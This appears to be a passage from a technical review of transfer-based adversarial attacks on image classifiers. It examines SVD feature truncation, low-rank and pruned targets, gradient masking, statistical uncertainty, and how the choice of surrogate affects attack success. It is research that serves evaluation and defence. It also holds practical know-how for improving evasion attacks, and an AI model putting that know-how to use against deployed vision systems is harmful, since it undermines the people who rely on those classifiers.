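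| Network | Pixel limit | Ordinary, attacked directly | Low-rank, attacked directly | Low-rank, transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 31.0 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 7.8 | 77.0 | 28.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 26.7 | 31.3 | 60.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 4.4 | 17.9 | 31.5 |

The low-rank ResNet-50 seems almost immune to direct attack, but transferred images do far more damage. This is a classic sign of gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist but the attacker can't find them by following the network's gradients. Sanyal and colleagues included the transferred images to guard against this problem, but it also affects their comparison with weight compression. On the same direct attack with a limit of 8, a ResNet-50 with pruned weights scored 14.5% and the low-rank one scored 78.5%, but the second figure is not trustworthy.

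The transferred results are more believable, and at a limit of 16 most of the attack survives. It is harder to judge whether low-rank features helped at all, because the table lacks the natural control, a second ordinary network trained separately from the surrogate. Transfer can be poor even between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 7% of the images built with DeepFool transferred between two such networks for handwritten digits, and 60% did for CIFAR-10.

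### A learned filter for singular components

*Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks Using SVD-Driven Feature Evolution* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a module that plugs into an image classifier and is designed specifically to defend against transferred attacks. The module uses the SVD to split an adversarial example into singular components, joins these along the channel dimension, and reconstructs features at several levels. It then weights the features according to the other channels, which is meant to suppress whatever contributes most to the attack. The paper reports that the module resists several types of transferred attack and achieves the best black-box robustness to date.

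This success doesn't show which components contain the perturbation. The module optimises its weights instead of cutting off components below a certain size, so it could work by suppressing large components, small ones or some of each. The reconstruction step could also remove part of the perturbation on its own. It would be more informative to report the average weight the module gives each component, separately for clean and attacked images. If the weights were lower for attacked images mainly in the last few components, that would be good evidence that the perturbation lies in the trailing directions.

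The robustness claim also covers only attackers who can't see the target. An attacker who knew about the module could train a copy, attach it to the surrogate and attack both together. Weng and colleagues' untargeted attack already differentiates through an SVD, so the SVD alone wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

### Pruned and quantised copies

Most experiments on transfer between compressed and uncompressed networks use pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Neither is low-rank compression. For example, an identity matrix with 1,000 rows has full rank even though 99.9% of its entries are zero. But these experiments still show how much changing the target's weights can disrupt transfer.

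Zhao and colleagues pruned and quantised two small networks, retrained them, and tested whether attacks transferred between the full and compressed versions. Adversarial images built on the full network remained effective against the compressed versions, though slightly less so at the pruning levels that best preserved accuracy. Images built on moderately pruned networks also fooled the full one, but those built on extremely sparse networks, which had usually lost much of their accuracy, did not. The researchers suggest that moderate pruning removes unimportant weights, leaving gradients that follow the most important features. This is close to the argument for truncating a surrogate, but applied to weights.

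Universal perturbations behave similarly. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) found that pruning after training hardly changed how well these perturbations transferred on CIFAR-10. Quantised networks appeared more robust when attacked directly, but the paper attributes this to gradient masking.

All of these targets are copies or close relatives of the surrogate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) instead tested adversarial examples built on ResNet-50 against networks from other families, before and after pruning. The pruned targets were about as vulnerable as their originals. Because both versions of each target differ from the surrogate in architecture, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of compression. The same design would suit feature truncation well.

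### Targets with low-rank weights

Schotthöfer and colleagues tested transferred adversarial images on low-rank networks compressed by about 95%. They retrained ImageNet-pretrained VGG networks on UCM, a set of aerial photographs, once with ordinary weights and once with low-rank ones. They then built the adversarial images with a single gradient step computed on the ordinary network. The attacker knew the target's architecture but not that its weights were low-rank.

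These are the accuracies for VGG-16, in percent. The step sizes limit the perturbation's total length.

| Target | Transferred, size 0.1 | Transferred, size 1.0 | Attacked directly, size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights (the surrogate itself) | 76.4 | 33.2 | 76.4 |
| Low-rank weights | 91.8 | 76.0 | 72.4 |
| Low-rank weights, controlled spectrum | 92.5 | 84.8 | 78.7 |

The low-rank network resisted these images far better than the ordinary one, but the images were made with the ordinary network's own gradients (first row), which is normally the easiest case for an attacker. A second ordinary network, retrained with a different random seed, might have resisted them just as well. When the attacker used the low-rank network's gradients instead, that network's accuracy at size 0.1 fell to 72.4%, below the ordinary network's. The low-rank network was therefore protected by the attacker's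 lack of access to it, and low rank made it slightly more vulnerable when the attacker had access.

*Exploring Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Low-rank Constrained Neural Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Park, Schotthöfer and Schnake, reached a less favourable conclusion. The attacker again built the images without knowing the low-rank parameters. Low-rank training was not a sufficient defence, and the low-rank networks sometimes did worse than expected compared with ordinary ones. Controlling the singular values of the weights during training improved robustness, much as it does against direct attacks.

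The earlier paper does this with a penalty on the small core matrix $S$ of each layer:

$$\mathcal R(S)=\|S^TS-\alpha^2I\|_F, \qquad \alpha^2=\frac{\|S\|_F^2}{r}.$$

The penalty is zero when all $r$ singular values are equal and grows as they spread out. For singular values of 3 and 1, $\alpha^2$ is 5 and the penalty is $\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\approx5.7$. If both were $\sqrt5$, the matrix would have the same overall size but no penalty. In one layer of VGG-16, the largest singular value was 1.97 times the smallest with ordinary training and 3.38 times with low-rank training. When this ratio is high, a small change in the input can cause a relatively large change in the output.

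The gain from a flatter spectrum suggests that part of the problem lies in the strongest directions that remain after low-rank training. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue this directly in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. Two layers with singular values $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(2,0,0,0)$ both have a Frobenius norm of 2, but the second can double the length of a perturbation, while the first can't lengthen it at all.

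For a more general version, let an $h\times h$ weight matrix have $k$ dominant singular values. Suppose the others make up a share $\eta$ of the total, and the smallest dominant value is $(1-b)$ times the largest. The dominant values then add up to at least $k(1-b)\sigma_1$ and exactly $(1-\eta)\sum_i\sigma_i$, and the full sum is at most $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$. Therefore

$$\sigma_1\le\frac{1-\eta}{1-b}\,\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

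As the weights concentrate in fewer directions, $k$ falls and the bound rises. But the bound is only an upper limit, and at rank one it exceeds the true value by a factor of $\sqrt h$, so the experiments are better evidence. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. They penalised the sum of the singular values to push the weights towards low rank, and held the Frobenius norm fixed. As the weights became more compressible, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the leading singular directions and changed the hidden features more.

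These directions aren't necessarily the largest components of the layer's features. The attacks were also direct, so they don't show how often a perturbation from an ordinary surrogate would line up with these directions. But the same researchers found that concentrating a network's weights in fewer neurons, another kind of compression, made it more vulnerable to universal perturbations, while making the weights larger did not. If one perturbation works on many images, the attacker only needs to find a direction to which the compressed target is consistently sensitive, and doesn't have to match each image's gradient.

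## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

The untargeted gain of about five points is too consistent to be due to sampling chance, but it is small compared with the gains from other changes, especially using a better surrogate. The targeted gain is harder to distinguish from chance. The untargeted attack also takes about a quarter longer to run, and Weng and colleagues didn't test how well the base attacks would do with the same extra time.

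### Sampling error on 1,000 images

An attack's success rate measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is its true success rate on all images of that kind. At 50% success on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3 points either way. If a researcher tested two attacks on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the target, the leading component raised the success of MI-FGSM from 50.6% to 55.2%. That 4.6-point gain would be only about two standard errors.

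But Weng and colleagues used the same images for both attacks, and this usually makes the comparison more precise. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new attack turns into successes, and $c$ the number that only the old one does. Images on which both succeed or both fail cancel out, so the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

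A gain of 4.6 points means that $b-c=46$. The standard error would be 1.0 point if $b=73$ images improved and $c=27$ got worse, but 1.7 points if 173 improved and 127 got worse. The paper gives only the success rates, so a reader can't tell which standard error is closer to the truth without $b$ and $c$, which would be easy to report.

The gains in the 100 untargeted comparisons range from 0.6 to 11.3 points. The comparisons share the same images and only four surrogates, so they aren't independent. A more cautious calculation treats each surrogate as one observation. The average gains were 5.4 points for Inception-v3, 3.9 for Inception-v4, 6.4 for Inception-ResNet-v2 and 3.7 for ResNet-152, so the 95% interval for the average gain is roughly 2.8 to 6.9 points. The interval excludes zero, but the calculation treats the four surrogates as a random sample of all networks, and three of them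 are closely related.

Results also vary when a surrogate is retrained. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared pairs of surrogates with the same architecture, training data and attack settings but different random starting weights, and found noticeable differences in how well their adversarial examples transferred. A standard error calculated from the images doesn't include this variation. Weng and colleagues used one set of weights per architecture, so their results apply most directly to those particular networks.

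In the targeted attack, truncation raised the average over ten convolutional models by only 0.8 to 2.0 points. Testing 1,000 images on ten models is less precise than testing 10,000 different images, because an attack that fails on one model often fails on the others for the same image. For an average near 75%, the standard error is between 0.4 points, if the models' results are unrelated, and 1.4 points, if they always agree. Pairing the results by image would reduce the error here too, but the baseline figures probably come from an earlier paper. The best evidence that the gain is real is that it appeared with all four surrogates.

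### What an average can hide

Including the surrogate in an average dilutes gains in transfer, as noted earlier, and it can even reverse a ranking, as in the targeted results of Wang and colleagues. SU, an attack that optimises the whole image together with a random crop of it, has an average success rate of 10.8%. IDAA, which mixes local regions of different adversarial images, averages 8.7%. But SU's average includes a 100% success rate on the ResNet-50 surrogate, where IDAA reached only 34.3%. On the 12 other models and defences, SU averages 3.4% and IDAA 6.6%, so IDAA transfers about twice as well despite its lower published average.

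An average gain can also come mostly from a few target models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Weng and colleagues report that truncating the clean features raised average targeted success from 39.2% to 40.9%. Nearly all of this gain came from Xception, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Inception-v4, which are relatives of the surrogate. Success on these three rose by 6.2 points on average, while success on the six unrelated networks fell by 0.3. This fits poorly with the method's aim of making the attack depend less on its surrogate. But success against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose from 8.6% to 15.8%, and success against five transformers rose by 2.7 points on average.

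### What else could the extra time buy?

On one graphics card, MI-FGSM took 23.4 seconds for 1,000 images without the leading component and 30.0 seconds with it. Weng and colleagues timed 11 base attacks, and adding the component increased running time by 22% to 31%. A fair comparison would therefore give the base attack the same extra computation.

MI-FGSM could use the additional 6.6 seconds to run about 13 steps instead of 10. VT-MI-FGSM could use 26 or 27 nearby images instead of 20, and S²I-FGSM could use about 25 altered copies instead of 20.

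Giving the base attack more steps might not improve transfer. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) tried this control for semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. When it raised PGD, which is I-FGSM with a random starting point, to 40 steps, the attack overfitted and transferred worse. The paper's own method did much better with comparable compute. An equal-compute test of the SVD attack should therefore let the base attack use its compute in whichever way works best on a separate set of images.

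Random resizing seems a better choice than the SVD. Under the common settings of Wang and colleagues, adding random resizing and padding to MI-FGSM raised mean success on unseen models and defences from 33.1% to 45.6%. In Weng and colleagues' timings, an attack with this step took 27.6 seconds, less than MI-FGSM with the SVD. The two studies used different surrogates and targets, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but 12.5 points is much more than the SVD's five. An attacker can also use both, since the leading component helped attacks that already resize the image.

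The choice of base attack matters even more for running time. With Inception-v3, plain SI-NI-FGSM took 110 seconds and averaged 72.2% on unseen models, while S²I-FGSM with the leading component took 891 seconds and averaged 63.4%. Momentum probably explains part of this, because SI-NI-FGSM includes it. Adding the leading component to SI-NI-FGSM took another 33 seconds and raised the average to 75.7%, slightly above VT-MI-FGSM with the leading component, which took 594 seconds. So adding the SVD to an efficient attack can be worth the extra time.

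Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) had already argued for comparing attacks by time in *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks. They objected to giving every attack the same number of steps, because an attacker cares about success within the available time and a step of one attack may take many times as long as a step of another. In their targeted tests, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, when both ran for 100 steps. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both ran for 30 minutes per batch.

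Suya and colleagues also warned against stopping when the attack succeeds on the surrogate. In their tests, this happened almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. MIDI-FGSM's success rate on the target rose from below 20% at 40 steps to nearly 80% with enough time. Against an adversarially trained target, however, untargeted success peaked at around ten steps, even though the surrogate's loss kept growing. The attacker can't see how success on the target changes with the number of steps, so a comparison at one fixed step count may favour whichever attack peaks there.

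Tests have since become broader, but they do not give every attack the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues run more than a hundred attacks under shared settings and include vision transformers and defences. They fix the number of steps at ten for most untargeted attacks and ask future papers to report how much computation they use. They also advise researchers to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because many papers evaluate fractional pixel values that these files cannot store.

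*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) proposes stricter tests. Its main protocol for untargeted attacks lowers the limit on how much each pixel can change from 16 to 4, so that visible distortion can't account for much of the success. It also uses only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack, so that errors the models already make don't inflate the success rates. The SVD attacks' main results all use a limit of 16. At 4, the gain could well be smaller or could disappear.

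### Where would the SVD attack rank?

Wang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include either SVD attack, so we don't know how they compare with other feature-based attacks. These are the benchmark's mean untargeted success rates, in percent, for competing attacks built on ResNet-50. The averages exclude ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | Main idea | Unseen models and defences |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Momentum only | 33 |
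| NAA | Disrupts features that matter most to the surrogate | 37 |
| FAUG | Adds random noise to features | 45 |
| DHF | Randomly alters late features | 45 |
| ILPD | Mixes clean and attacked features | 60 |
| P2FA | Perturbs important features, then maps them back to pixels | 67 |
| BFA | Separates surrogate-specific features from shared ones | 69 |
| DRA | Fine-tunes the surrogate | 86 |
| OPS | Samples many image transformations and perturbations | 90 |

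Feature-based attacks vary widely in success. In the benchmark, BFA and P2FA more than double MI-FGSM's success rate, but six of the 17 attacks in the group of alternative loss functions, which includes most feature-based attacks, have lower average success rates than MI-FGSM. FIA and NAA, which the SVD attack mostly beat, do only slightly better than MI-FGSM there, so they may be weak baselines. The settings may have put NAA at a disadvantage, though, since it fooled its own surrogate on only 84.7% of images, compared with 98.1% in Weng and colleagues' tests on Inception-v3.

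With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the leading component raised MI-FGSM by 4.6 points. The same gain in this benchmark would bring MI-FGSM to about 38%, well below the two attacks that alter features at random. This is only a rough guess, because the benchmark's targets are more varied.

Wang and colleagues caution against ranking attacks of different types, since an attacker can combine them. The leading component might still add something to BFA or OPS, though it could add little to OPS, which already fools most of the undefended models more than 95% of the time.

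### The surrogate matters more

DRA uses the same base attack as the first row of the table and changes only the surrogate. It fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that the network's gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely, and success rises by 53 points. The attacker has to do this extra training only once and can then attack any number of images.

Even the choice between existing networks as surrogates makes a large difference. Weng and colleagues report targeted-attack results for four surrogates, so they can be compared on the same targets. The table shows mean success in percent on seven convolutional networks and five transformers, none of which served as a surrogate. The number before each arrow is for mixing in complete clean features, and the number after it is for removing their leading component.

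| Surrogate | Seven convolutional targets | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 32.9 → 35.2 | 9.0 → 11.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.7 → 61.6 | 16.2 → 16.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.3 → 71.2 | 21.8 → 22.6 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 75.4 → 77.5 | 50.7 → 52.7 |

Truncation adds between 0.7 and 2.7 points, while replacing Inception-v3 with the adversarially trained ResNet-50 adds more than 40 points on either group of targets. Against transformers, switching from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the adversarially trained one is enough to add 29 points. The adversarial training was very mild, with perturbations of total length at most 0.1.

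Awad and colleagues found that switching from ordinary to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the average accuracy of ordinary targets from 32.88% to 26.58%. This 6.3-point drop is close to the untargeted SVD gain and smaller than the 35-point change described earlier, which was for adversarially trained targets.

Their settings differ from Weng and colleagues'. They used an untargeted attack called MIG, which sums gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, and averaged their results over four small surrogates of each kind and eight larger targets. Their adversarial training allowed each pixel to change by up to 2. They also report the targets' accuracy on all 2,000 images, so images the targets would misclassify without an attack count towards the attack's success. One adversarially trained target, a DenseNet-201, classified only 64.89% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

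*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also found a modest effect on ImageNet. It modelled an attacker who chooses both the attack and the surrogate. Letting the attacker use defended surrogates as well as undefended ones raised the expected loss of accuracy by 4.22 points on ImageNet and 12.58 on CIFAR-10. The benefit of a better surrogate therefore depends heavily on the targets and on what the attacker would otherwise have used.

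Stopping a surrogate's training early can also make attacks transfer better. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), attacks on such surrogates beat a leading feature-based method by seven to ten points. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) offers a possible reason why both early stopping and robust training work. Across many surrogates, attack success correlated strongly with how smooth the surrogate's loss was and how similar the surrogate was to the target.

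Both quantities are worth measuring for a truncated surrogate. If truncation works by smoothing the loss, an attacker might get the same benefit from a smoother surrogate, and applying the SVD to that surrogate should then help little. The targeted results don't fit that prediction well, since truncation helped the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more than the ordinary one. But the SVD alters only the clean features in the targeted attack, so the untargeted attack would be a better test. Weng and colleagues ran the untargeted attack only on ordinarily trained surrogates.
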